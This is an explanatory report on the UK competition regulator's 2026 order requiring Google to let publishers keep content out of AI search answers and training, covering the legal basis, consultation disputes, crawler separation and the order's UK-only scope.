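# Google's worldwide extension of the AI search opt-out ordered by the UK

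## Google's AI answers, the older publisher controls and the UK's powers over Google

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers in Google Search without losing their place in the ordinary results. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) outlines the order, which covers only the answers that Google shows to users in the UK. The same day, Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was testing a new setting to let website owners do this. Website owners in other countries, including the US, have since reported seeing the same setting, according to *Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond the UK*, a blog post by the marketing agency Herdl.

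Google's AI answers take two main forms. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above the ordinary links on a results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of search in which an AI answer replaces the list of links. Both are AI search features, as are similar answers elsewhere in Google Search. The UK order defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes a plumber with a website as well as a newspaper.

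### How Google makes an AI answer

Google collects web pages for both AI answers and ordinary search results with the same program, its main crawler, Googlebot. Googlebot copies the pages, and Google stores what it needs from the copies in its index, the database it consults when someone searches. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), the January document that proposed the order, Google uses this material to display ordinary listings, produce AI answers in Search, supply AI products outside Search such as the Gemini assistant, and develop the AI models behind them. Most of the dispute arises because one crawler collects the material for all these uses.

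Google's systems determine whether an AI Overview would add anything to the ordinary search links. Often no Overview appears, according to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*. Before answering, the model may generate a set of related queries and run them at the same time, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". In an example from a newer Google guide, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

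Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve pages from the index for these queries. The model uses specific information from those pages to write its answer, and Google adds links to pages that support it. Because of the extra queries, the links can include pages that a single ordinary search would not have found. AI Overviews and AI Mode may also use different models and techniques, so they can cite different sites for the same question.

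Feeding retrieved web pages to a model when it answers, so that the answer is based on them, is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Google told a House of Lords committee in its *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) that grounding guides a model's output and reduces the chance that the model will invent content.

Developers can also use a page to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal parameters on a large body of data before anyone uses it. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round of training. A page's effect on the parameters is hard to remove. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the statement of reasons for the order, records that Google told the regulator it could not feasibly remove content already in its models. Grounding is much easier to undo, because once Google stops retrieving a page, it generates the next answer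 without it.

The two uses also affect a publisher's business differently. A grounded answer can give a reader the substance of a particular article within hours of publication, and so compete directly with a visit to the site. The effect of training is more diffuse. Google relied on this difference when it argued to the CMA that a control over fine-tuning was unrelated to concerns about lost traffic. Publishers replied that Google could use fine-tuning to get round an opt-out that covered only grounding.

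To appear as a link in an AI answer, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, the lines of descriptive text under a result's title. Before June 2026, Google told site owners that there were no other technical requirements, so a publisher that allowed snippets for a page also allowed Google to use that page to ground AI answers.

### What publishers could block before June 2026

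Publishers did have controls, and the table shows how these affect Search, according to the CMA's consultation and Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*.

| Control | Where the publisher sets it | Effect on AI search features | Effect on the ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | A text file for the whole site | Google cannot collect the page for grounding | Lost in practice |
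| noindex | A tag on the page or in the server's response | Page disappears | Page disappears |
| nosnippet | The same | No grounding on the page's content | Link stays, descriptive text goes |
| max-snippet | The same | Grounding only up to a set number of characters | Description cut to the same number |
| data-nosnippet | A mark around a passage | Passage left out | Passage left out of the description |
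| Google-Extended | robots.txt | None on grounding | None |

Robots.txt, the bluntest of these controls, is a file that sites use to tell crawlers which addresses to avoid. A rule against Googlebot stops Google from collecting the pages at all. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, told the CMA that blocking Googlebot "is not commercially viable for most publishers", and the regulator agreed that publishers had no realistic option but to let Google crawl their content. The CMA analysed data from a set of news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Publishers can block other AI companies' crawlers without risking those visits, which is part of why the regulator concluded that Google could get content for AI answers in a way its competitors could not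 match.

A noindex tag removes the page that carries it from Google's search results as well as its AI answers. The tag doesn't work if robots.txt also blocks the page, because Googlebot has to read the page to find the tag.

Nosnippet comes closest to what publishers wanted. It keeps the link in the ordinary results and stops Google from using the page as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. But it also removes the text that helps a searcher decide whether to click. The CMA thought this was likely to harm a site's ranking as well as its traffic. It cited Google's own research, in which showing less detail about publishers' content cut their traffic by 45%.

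The true effect of nosnippet in 2026 could well be some way from 45%. Google published that figure in February 2019, in a blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, when it had an interest in showing how much snippets were worth to publishers. The display it tested was only broadly like the one nosnippet produces, and the research predates AI answers in Search. The CMA also relied on internal Google data, which it blacked out in the published document. Still, it is hard to see how the effect could be trivial, and Google is badly placed to dispute a figure it published itself.

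Max-snippet applies one limit to both the description in a search listing and the text available to Google's AI features. A publisher who sets it at 20 allows twenty characters for each, so any description long enough to attract readers is also available for grounding. Data-nosnippet is more flexible, because it lets a publisher block part of a page from both uses. A newspaper could block everything except its opening paragraph, which would keep a usable description in the listing. But that paragraph could still be used for grounding, and in news writing the first paragraph usually holds most of the news.

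Neither control covers everything on a page. Google can still use structured data, the machine-readable labels that sites add to get richer listings for things like recipes. A licence agreement also overrides a max-snippet limit. Changes to the tags take effect only after Google crawls the page again, which Google says can take from several days to several months.

Google's *An update on web publisher controls* introduced Google-Extended in September 2023 to let sites decide whether to help improve Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI, a platform for software developers. Publishers list Google-Extended in robots.txt as if it were a crawler, but it is not a separate crawler. Google's existing crawlers still collect the pages, as its list of crawlers explains, and the entry controls only what Google may do with the content afterwards. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google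 to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports, citing the CMA's decision, that the setting already applied worldwide before the UK order.

Google has consistently said that using Google-Extended does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search. Sites could therefore use it with little risk to their Search traffic, but it did not keep their content out of AI answers in Search. A Google spokesperson confirmed this to the trade journalist Schwartz, in *Google-Extended does not stop Google Search Generative Experience*, when AI Overviews were still an experiment called Search Generative Experience. The spokesperson said AI was "built into Search, not bolted on", so site owners who objected should use robots.txt rules for Googlebot, or noindex. Schwartz's article included an AI answer that drew on VentureBeat, a technology news site that had already disallowed Google-Extended.

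Even outside Search, publishers were unsure what the setting covered. In October 2024 the Financial Times told the Lords committee that Google-Extended applied only to training, and that publishers could escape grounding only by leaving Google Search entirely. Google disputed this, saying that Google-Extended also kept content out of grounding in Gemini and Vertex AI, and that the snippet controls applied to AI Overviews. The newspaper had therefore misread how the control worked outside Search, but its complaint was more accurate for AI Overviews, because the snippet controls had the drawback already described.

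Google rewrote its description of Google-Extended on 25 April 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reproduces the new text, which covers training future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and grounding in those products. Nine months later, the CMA still found it unclear whether the setting applied to other AI-generated content outside Search. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the new setting, now directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models that write AI answers in Search, a use that the April 2025 text did not mention.

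So a publisher could leave Search, stay in it with a severely limited listing, or keep a full listing and accept that Google would ground AI answers on the page. Documents from the US government's monopoly case against Google show that the company had considered another arrangement. An internal slide set out six options for publisher control, ranging from doing nothing new to an opt-out from AI Overviews alone, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025). Tobitt (2025), in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, reports that Google considered letting publishers refuse grounding while staying in the search results, but treated this as a "hard red line", partly because the area was "evolving into a space for monetisation". Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reports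 another reason from the documents, that giving publishers a choice would make training AI models in search too complicated.

The objection about complexity has some merit for an opt-out from training, because Google uses its models for several Search tasks at once, including ranking. It is much weaker for an opt-out from grounding, because a system can skip a page during retrieval without changing the model. The control that Google launched in June 2026 is an opt-out from grounding. It keeps a site's content out of the AI answers but does not affect training, and Google may still use the content to help Search understand language. This suggests that the older arrangement was largely a commercial choice, even if an opt-out from training would be difficult to engineer.

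Publishers also had little information to judge the benefits and drawbacks of controls such as nosnippet. Search Console, the free Google tool website owners use to see search data and change settings for their sites, counted visits from AI search features in the general search total. The CMA noted that Google did not tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI Overviews, and that its terms of service barred them from scraping results pages to find out.

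### The UK regime and Google's designation

The CMA can change this under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose digital markets regime came into force on 1 January 2025. The Act lets the CMA designate a powerful firm and then write rules for its future conduct, whereas older competition law generally requires a regulator to prove that a dominant firm has abused its position before imposing a remedy.

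To give a firm strategic market status, the CMA must decide that the firm's market power in a digital activity is large and lasting, and that its position there is strategically important, as SCL's *CMA confirms that Google has strategic market status in search services* (2025) explains. The activity must have a link to the UK. The firm's turnover must be above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion globally, according to the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), an introduction to the regime that accompanied the January proposals. Designation lasts five years under the Act. It doesn't imply wrongdoing or impose any rule of conduct by itself.

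The rules come afterwards, as conduct requirements, which the Act permits for only three aims. Fair dealing means that a firm treats users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms. Open choices means that users can choose freely between the firm's services and those of others. Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to understand a service and decide whether to use it. The UK order relies on fair dealing and on trust and transparency. A publisher counts as a "user" of a search engine that copies its pages because the Act defines using a service to include any interaction with it, direct or indirect.

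The Act also limits conduct requirements to a closed list of types. The most relevant type here allows the CMA to stop a firm from requiring or incentivising users of one of its products to use another alongside it. The CMA treated Google's AI services and its traditional search engine as two such products. This closely matches the publishers' complaint that they had to accept the AI use to get the search listing.

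Before imposing a requirement, the CMA must consult the public and consider the likely benefits, particularly those for consumers. It therefore cannot rely on publishers' lost income alone, and has to connect that loss to what people read. It argued that publishers with more control over their content could invest more in it.

The requirement must also be proportionate, which under the CMA's guidance involves four conditions:

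- it is effective in achieving its aim;
- it is no more onerous than it needs to be;
- it is the least onerous option, if the CMA has identified several that would be equally effective;
- it does not produce disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

The CMA usually weighs costs and benefits "in the round" rather than trying to put precise numbers on them, which leaves it a fair amount of discretion. But the rule about equally effective options can decide a case, and it was directly relevant to crawler separation, the alternative of making Google use two different programs to collect pages for search and for AI. A requirement can stay in force for as long as the designation does. The CMA must keep the requirement under review and may vary or revoke it at any time, but must consult before revoking it.

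The Act allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement without reasonable excuse, and daily penalties of up to 5% of daily worldwide turnover while the breach continues. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum single fine would be about $35 billion. Nothing suggests that the CMA would fine Google anywhere near that much, but the penalty is based on global sales even though the rule is for UK users. Companies harmed by a breach can also enforce a requirement themselves, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *The Tiger Awakes*, which they could not do with a voluntary commitment.

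The CMA's first investigation under the Act was into Google. It opened in January 2025 and ended on 10 October 2025 with the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), which designated Google in general search and search advertising. The evidence strongly indicated market power. Google had held over 90% of the UK market among traditional search engines for at least 15 years, and it handled between five and ten searches a day per UK citizen. More than 200,000 UK firms spent over £10 billion a year on its search advertising.

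The CMA expected this position to last for at least another five years. Google controls the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, through which many people reach a search engine, and it pays Apple large sums to be the default on Apple devices. The CMA saw some AI assistants as an emerging competitive threat, but thought it too uncertain whether that threat would be sustained. It based its view of Google's strategic significance on the many businesses that reach their customers through Google and the effect that a change in the layout of the results page can have on them.

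The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Google Search. It excluded the Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. However, Google also uses pages that Googlebot has collected for Search to train and ground Gemini, and the CMA drafted its rule for publishers to cover both uses.

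## From the UK proposal in January 2026 to the order of 3 June

The CMA published its draft on 28 January 2026 and took comments until 25 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority opened consultation on conduct requirements*. The rule for publishers was one of four proposals for Google Search. Under the draft, publishers could stop Google from using their pages to ground AI features in Search, and to ground or train its AI products outside Search. The draft did not cover fine-tuning of the models that write AI answers in Search.

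Part of the CMA's evidence came from a randomised experiment Google had run on searches that would normally trigger an AI Overview. Publishers got fewer clicks when the Overview appeared. The CMA called the effect of Google's AI answers on publishers' traffic significant, but redacted the size of the drop.

### Google's position between January and June

Google said the same day that it was "now exploring updates to our controls" that would let sites opt out of AI search features specifically, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026) reports. According to the January document, Google had already told the CMA that an opt-out from grounding was technically feasible. It was still unclear how much work the control would take and how much of the CMA's list Google would accept.

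On 11 February Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, spoke at a conference for publishers in London. According to *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026), she called the new controls a "huge engineering project" because AI is integral to how Search works. According to *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (PPC Land, 2026), the difficulty was keeping pages out of AI answers while still indexing and ranking them normally. Connal's remark doesn't contradict what Google had told the CMA, since a feasible project can also be large. But Tobitt reports no cost or timetable from her, so the article is weak evidence of how hard the work was.

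By 18 March Google had moved from exploring an opt-out to developing one. Google (2026) said in a blog post that it was "developing further updates to our controls" to let sites opt out of AI features in Search. Reuters' *Google developing options to allow AI opt-out in search* (2026) presented this as an attempt to address the regulator's concerns. The CMA published the responses to its consultation on the same day, according to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. Google's post gave no launch date and did not mention page-level choice or fine-tuning. Google later told the CMA that it expected to launch parts of the control in June.

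On 19 May Google announced further changes to Search, including more use of AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. The CMA said that its order would apply to these changes too, and that it might need further measures. It issued the order on 3 June and called it a "world first". *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping* (Chan, 2026) repeated that description for an international audience. The CMA told Parliament that requirements on fair ranking and on moving search data to other services followed shortly afterwards.

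### What the order requires

The CMA's binding *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls over both grounding and training, inside and outside Search. The duties apply to AI output shown to people in the UK. The companion *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the CMA reads each duty. Google may depart from that reading if it can show it still complies with the order.

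In practice the CMA expects two settings. One is Google-Extended, which Google must change where necessary to cover grounding outside Search and all training, including fine-tuning of the models behind AI search features. The other controls grounding in Search. The training opt-out applies only to future training, so Google doesn't have to remove content that it has already added to a model.

The control over grounding in Search must work for single pages and for directories, which are groups of pages under the same part of a site's address. A newspaper could then withdraw only its recipes, or one article that an AI Overview keeps getting wrong. The controls must also cover new AI features as Google develops them. To prevent arguments about product names, the CMA wants Google to define the controls' scope by function, so that they cover services that produce a substantial amount of AI-written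 output from publishers' content in response to queries.

Google must not get round an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. It may, however, use open-source datasets whose makers obtained the content legally. Many publishers objected to this exception because the legality of some datasets is contested. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, asked the CMA to limit the exception to datasets whose makers had complied with UK copyright law. The CMA kept the exception as it was, reasoning that anyone can use open-source data. The exception probably leaves a bigger gap for training than for grounding, since a dataset soon goes out of date.

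The order also bars Google from penalising publishers that opt out, for example by ranking their pages lower in the ordinary results. Opted-out pages should keep their snippets, which publishers lose when they use nosnippet. The CMA objects to ranking signals meant to push opted-out pages down, but accepts that Google may not be able to control every indirect effect on ranking. It softened its position on display after the consultation. The January draft prohibited any difference in how Google displayed opted-out pages in ordinary results, whereas the June notes cover adverse changes that Google makes in order to treat those pages differently. Purpose is harder to prove than a visible difference, so a publisher that loses traffic after opting out may struggle to show a breach.

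To help publishers decide whether to opt out, the order requires Google to publish clear explanations of how it uses their content for training and grounding, and of what each control does and doesn't cover. Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it would significantly harm its business, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. It may not withhold information just because publishers might opt out after seeing it.

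Google must also give each publisher figures for AI search features, separate from those for the rest of Search:

- impressions, or how often an AI answer displays the publisher's content;
- clicks from those answers to the publisher's site;
- the click-through rate, which is clicks as a percentage of impressions.

Google has said that AI Overviews send "higher quality" clicks, from visitors who are more likely to do something valuable, such as subscribe. Publishers told the CMA that they had no way to check this. Google replied that most of them could already judge the quality of visits with Search Console and their own analytics. The CMA disagreed and required Google to identify which visits come from AI search features, so that publishers can see what those visitors do next.

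The last main duty is attribution. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach the source. The January draft would have required Google to link to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it was hard to determine which sources had done so, and that the rule might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA dropped the phrase. It also dropped a proposal for Google to publish measures of how factually accurate its answers are, because competitors would not have to do the same. Google must still explain how it checks accuracy.

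### Dates and reporting

Under the order, most duties start on 3 December 2026, six months after its publication, and Google has three more months to introduce page-level control. Some publishers had argued that even six months was too long, because Google could build on its existing systems. The reporting dates come from the CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

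| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Google's written plan for complying |
| 3 December 2026 | All duties except page-level control |
| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report, on 3 June to 3 December 2026 |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level control over grounding in Search |
| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report, on the next six months |
| 3 July 2028, then yearly | Reports covering twelve months each |
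| 10 October 2030 | Order ends with Google's designation, unless the CMA acts sooner or renews it |

Each report must include data on how many publishers use the controls, or how many pages and sites they have withdrawn. Google must also describe how it tests the controls and what complaints it has received. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, which Google called inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided against one, but it can still commission an outside expert if it has doubts.

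### Page-level control and fine-tuning

Google lost two of the main arguments in the consultation. It said that page-level control would require constant re-crawling, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would make Search inconsistent for users. It also said that withdrawing individual pages would not fix systematic errors in AI answers. Publishers wanted to make different choices for different material and negotiate over each separately. The Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a UK trade body, said that Google could use a tag like those it already reads on web pages.

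The CMA sided with the publishers. Google already offered comparable choices page by page, and the regulator had seen no evidence that the new control would increase crawling. It thought that many sites could withdraw some pages without much harm but not others, so fewer would use a control that covered the whole site, and Google would be under less pressure to make inclusion worthwhile. In later talks Google confirmed that page-level control was feasible but said it needed nine months.

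The CMA allowed the nine months. It also moved the requirement from the explanatory notes into the order itself, which left Google less room to propose something else. Google also objected that building a control would be damaging if the industry then settled on a different standard. This concern seems fair, because a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is discussing how sites should signal their preferences about AI. The CMA said it would consider changing the order if another standard emerged.

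Fine-tuning was a harder question, and the CMA changed its mind about it. Google had argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information and does not supply the current facts in an answer. It said a model that relied only on its training would often be out of date and prone to inventing things, so it could not replace a publisher's site. Google also said it used fine-tuned models to rank content and understand queries, so if publishers could withhold content from fine-tuning, it might rank that content wrongly or have to maintain duplicate models. The CMA left fine-tuning out of the January draft.

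Publishers answered that their content was valuable for fine-tuning whether or not this use reduced their traffic, and that they needed control over it to bargain. Some also disputed the technical point, saying that ranking systems and systems that generate text were already separate. Google then told the CMA that it could keep content withheld through Google-Extended out of future fine-tuning for models used only to write AI answers in Search, and that it did not expect to need an additional control.

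That concession made it hard to argue that the cost would be high, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the order. Models with more than one use may still cause disagreement. Google's assurance covered models used *exclusively* for AI answers, while the order covers "the models used to generate responses" in AI search features, without that qualification. If Google uses one model both to rank pages and to write answers, the order appears to cover it, but the assurance does not.

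### Choices and data for each AI feature

Many publishers wanted separate controls for grounding, training and fine-tuning. Several also wanted to be able to opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. They pointed out that the two features work differently for users, and worried that if Google bundled them, publishers who felt unable to leave AI Overviews because of their prominence might have to accept AI Mode as well. Google replied that Search is an integrated product and not a collection of separable features.

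The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective, but it had not seen evidence that they were necessary, and it thought they might be a greater burden for Google and too complicated for publishers to use well. It reached a similar view on splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding. Google had warned that publishers would "free-ride" by allowing grounding, which can bring them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA didn't need to settle that point, because it found no evidence that a split was necessary to address its concerns.

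The most common request about the figures that Google must supply was for separate data on each feature. The Financial Times, the BBC, Skyscanner and Trainline were among those who asked for this. Some respondents said that AI Overviews and AI Mode send different amounts of traffic, and that they could adapt their content if they knew which feature the traffic came from. Google said that users increasingly move between the two within one search, so separate counts would misrepresent what people do. It also said that the figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time, partly for reasons that the CMA blacked out.

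The CMA again sided with Google. It had invited more evidence on the level of detail in January, but left it unchanged in June. The decision has some logic, because a publisher with only one switch for all AI search features can use combined figures to decide how to set it. But it also makes the case for separate controls harder to prove. The CMA rejected those controls partly for lack of evidence, and publishers would need data for each feature to show, for example, that AI Mode reduces their visits more than AI Overviews do. Publishers can recover a little of this data from their own analytics, but only if Google's labels distinguish the features, which the order does not require.

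### Opt-in consent and payment

Some publishers objected to the idea of an opt-out. They argued that they had allowed Google to crawl their pages so that it could list and link to them, and that AI answers went beyond that permission. DMG Media wanted Google to obtain express consent first, as websites must do for some uses of personal data under data protection law. An opt-out lets Google use the content of a site whose owner has never heard of the control, which an opt-in would prevent.

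Two other respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, doubted that an opt-out would work and proposed mandatory licensing. They cited the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which gave publishers the right to refuse use of their content or demand a fee, and argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined it. Google objected that parts of the proposal could interfere with the UK government's work on AI and copyright, and leave Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals.

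The CMA replied to both that its order deals with Google's market power and is independent of copyright policy. It therefore kept the opt-out and did not require payment. It expects publishers to gain bargaining power indirectly, because Google will have to make inclusion attractive to those who can now leave. Google was already paying for some content. Tobitt reports that, at the conference where Connal spoke, the Financial Times announced it had licensed its journalism for Google's AI pilot projects. The CMA plans to watch for more such deals as a sign that the order is working.

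Publishers' threat to leave may not be credible. Several respondents thought that AI Overviews had become too prominent for publishers to give up appearing in them. A single publisher's departure may also do Google little harm if other sites carry the same facts, though losing exclusive reporting or specialist data would matter more. The CMA acknowledged the concern but did not resolve it. It has since told Parliament that it will monitor what publishers earn and could bring forward further measures, including work on payment, if the order does not produce a fair exchange.

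### Crawler separation

Many publishers and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare preferred crawler separation. With separate crawlers, a publisher could use robots.txt to block only the one that collects pages for AI, and could see in its own server records what Google had collected and for which purpose. Supporters thought this would make Google easier to monitor and help outside firms build licensing marketplaces. The University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”* reports a similar warning from academics who broadly supported the CMA's approach, that an opt-out might not be workable and Google might have to separate its crawlers.

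Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt Search without any tangible benefit to consumers. Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, also told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate. But the Association of Online Publishers noted that Microsoft and OpenAI operate separate crawlers. Other publishers said that Google's cost estimates were hard to reconcile with the several crawlers it already runs, and that a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers.

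The CMA concluded that separation and improved controls would be about equally effective, so it had to choose the less onerous option. It chose improved controls because it judged separation materially more expensive. It said Google's other crawlers were a poor guide to the cost of separation because they work on a much smaller scale. It cited figures from May 2025 showing that Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler for 3.3% and its remaining crawlers for 4.3%. A small extra load on each publisher's server would also add up to a large cost across all the sites in Google's index.

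The publishers' best chance was to show that separation would work better, and their best argument was that it would be easier to verify. A publisher that blocks a crawler can check its own records to see whether the crawler stayed away, but it cannot see what Google does with a page after collecting it. The CMA answered that separation would not remove this problem, because Google would still need to collect the page for Search and could then pass its copy to an AI system internally. Someone would therefore have to monitor Google's systems either way.

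This answer is sound but incomplete. Separate crawlers would still have given publishers some direct evidence, but the CMA considered the extra data unnecessary for its aim. The cost comparison is harder for outsiders to judge because it relied partly on the broad scale of Google's own estimates, which publishers disputed.

### Google's March announcement as evidence of cost

The CMA also had to show that the order would not create disadvantages out of proportion to its aim. Its January assessment had found the likely costs acceptable, and in the final decision the CMA said that Google's statement of 18 March supported this assessment. It reasoned that if Google was already developing an opt-out from AI search features, the burden of providing the required controls was "unlikely to be high".

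The inference is reasonable but limited. Google already faced a proposed order when it made the announcement, and a company in that position may start work it considers expensive. The announcement is therefore better evidence that Google could build the control than that the control was cheap. If anything, Connal's description of the project five weeks earlier suggests a higher cost. The announcement also covered only an opt-out from AI features in Search, not the order's requirements on fine-tuning, data or attribution.

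For some of those other duties, the CMA had separate admissions from Google, which had said that page-level control was feasible within nine months and that the training duty would probably not require an additional control. The CMA also pointed to existing tools that Google could build on, such as Google-Extended. The March statement was part of a larger case about cost, and the order would probably have stood without it.

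The CMA admitted that it could not estimate the benefits precisely but judged them "potentially very large". Google said the regulator had overestimated them by overstating how much of news publishers' traffic comes from its search engine. The CMA replied that the benefits it had not counted would outweigh any such error, and gathered no further evidence. Because the benefits were so uncertain, the case for proportionality depended heavily on the costs being modest, which made Google's cooperation useful to the regulator.

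Google had not publicly committed to the full list of duties, and it could have withdrawn or narrowed a voluntary control at any time. The order requires it to keep the controls available for UK search results until October 2030, unless the CMA varies or revokes the requirement first. The announcement could still have supported an argument against the order, since a rule adds less if the company already plans to act.

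## How far the UK order reached and why Google went further

The order protects publishers in every country, but only in AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Under the order, a newspaper in Ohio can keep its articles out of AI Overviews shown in Manchester, but not out of those shown in Ohio. Google's worldwide control covers both, although the order required it to cover only those shown in the UK.

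### The January wording and the redraft

The CMA settled on this rule only after the consultation. Its January draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google's search services. The draft set no other geographical limit on Google's duties, such as letting publishers withhold pages from grounding.

Read literally, the draft applied far beyond the UK. People in the UK can reach almost any public website through Google, so the Ohio newspaper would have counted as a publisher, and the draft did not limit the newspaper's right to answers shown in the UK. Google told the CMA that, without clarification, the rule could cover the use of foreign publishers' content in answers to people outside the UK. Two trade bodies, the News Media Association and the Publishers Association, also asked about the rule's territorial scope.

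The CMA responded by changing the limit in its final notice, which defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web. A new paragraph applies the main duties to AI output "shown to any natural or legal persons located in the UK", which means people and organisations. Whether the order applies therefore depends on the user's location, regardless of the publisher's home country. The CMA presented the change as a clarification consistent with its original definition, though it narrowed the literal text.

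Google may rely on the location a user's device reports, according to the CMA's notes. A tourist from Ohio searching in London would therefore normally count as a UK user, and a Londoner searching on holiday in Spain would not.

Suppose the Ohio newspaper and one in Leeds each have readers in both countries, and both want to keep their articles out of AI answers. The table shows who decides in each case.

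| Publisher | Where the user is | January draft, read literally | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds newspaper | UK | Order would apply | Order applies |
| Leeds newspaper | US | Order would apply | Google's choice |
| Ohio newspaper | UK | Order would apply | Order applies |
| Ohio newspaper | US | Order would apply, if people in the UK can also find the site through Google | Google's choice |

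The order leaves a gap for British publishers too. It gives the Guardian no right to object when someone in New York sees an AI Overview based on a Guardian article. The CMA noted that the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and the Independent about a quarter of its revenue in the US. It reasonably took these figures as a sign that UK publishers make most of their money at home, but they also show how much of a large publisher's business can fall outside the order.

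The same limit applies to the duties on data and attribution. Google must tell the Ohio newspaper how often AI answers in the UK displayed its articles, and must take reasonable steps to attribute them properly in those answers. Neither duty covers answers shown in the US.

### Why the CMA chose the user's location

The CMA included foreign publishers mainly because of concerns about competition between publishers. If only British sites could opt out, a Leeds newspaper might withdraw its report of a football transfer from AI Overviews, and Google could base the Overview on an Ohio newspaper's report of the same transfer. The Leeds newspaper would lose its link in the answer, and the Ohio newspaper, which could not opt out, would get any clicks. The CMA thought that giving every publisher the same options would reduce this risk.

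It would only reduce it, though. The Ohio newspaper may prefer to stay in the answer and get the traffic, and the order doesn't stop it from doing so.

The CMA also wanted the same standard of attribution for all content that UK users see, wherever it comes from. It thought a rule based on users' location would be practical, because Google already monitors where they are. A rule based on publishers would have raised difficult questions about which ones count as British, especially those with foreign owners or several national editions.

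In this part of its decision, the CMA did not discuss the limits of its legal powers. It said the new scope would address the problems it had found "while avoiding unintended consequences", but did not name those consequences. It probably meant the one Google had raised, that a UK rule would govern what Americans see about American publishers.

The CMA did not rely on benefits abroad to justify the order. Its illustrative calculations counted only content shown to UK users. In January, the CMA estimated that if the rule supported 0.2% of UK web publishers' digital revenue, they would gain between £6 million and £17 million a year. Supporting 0.2% of the web content that people in the UK view would be worth a further £26 million to £94 million a year to those people. The 0.2% is an assumption, so these figures show the scale of the market more than the likely effect of the order. In June,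 the CMA added in a footnote that the benefits would be higher if Google introduced the control globally.

### The rule against retaliation

Because the order covered only UK answers, Google could have respected a publisher's opt-out in the UK and then ranked that publisher's pages lower in another country. The CMA said that publishers might perceive this risk, and it added a separate rule to address it. It didn't claim that Google planned to lower their rankings.

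In the January draft, the ban on downranking was one of the duties about the controls. The redraft limited those duties to UK output, so keeping the ban among them might have protected a publisher's ranking only in the UK. The CMA instead moved the ban to its own paragraph, paragraph 9, and applied the UK limit only to paragraphs 3 to 8. Paragraph 9, which also bans attempts to stop publishers from using the controls, does not mention any country.

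Under the paragraph's plain wording, if the Ohio newspaper withdraws from AI answers in the UK, Google may not punish it in search results shown in Ohio. This is probably as far as the order reaches outside the UK. It is less certain that the CMA could enforce the rule there. The paragraph applies to "general search" as the CMA defined it when it designated Google, and the CMA can designate a firm only for an activity linked to the UK. Google could argue that its American results fall outside that definition.

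The rule also lets Google try to influence publishers. According to the CMA's notes, Google may promote the benefits of appearing in AI answers and negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls. It could presumably pay a newspaper to keep appearing in AI answers, as long as it did not penalise the paper for opting out.

The rule also doesn't cover indirect effects of an opt-out that Google may be unable to control. Google gave the CMA the example of a publisher that leaves AI Overviews and has fewer chances to attract clicks as a result, which may then affect its traffic further.

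### What Google announced on 3 June

On the day of the order, Google published a blog post announcing its control, a new switch in Search Console, and new figures on how a site's pages appear in AI answers. Google said it was starting with a subset of website owners in the UK, "allowing for thorough testing before rolling ...". It gave no date for the worldwide release.

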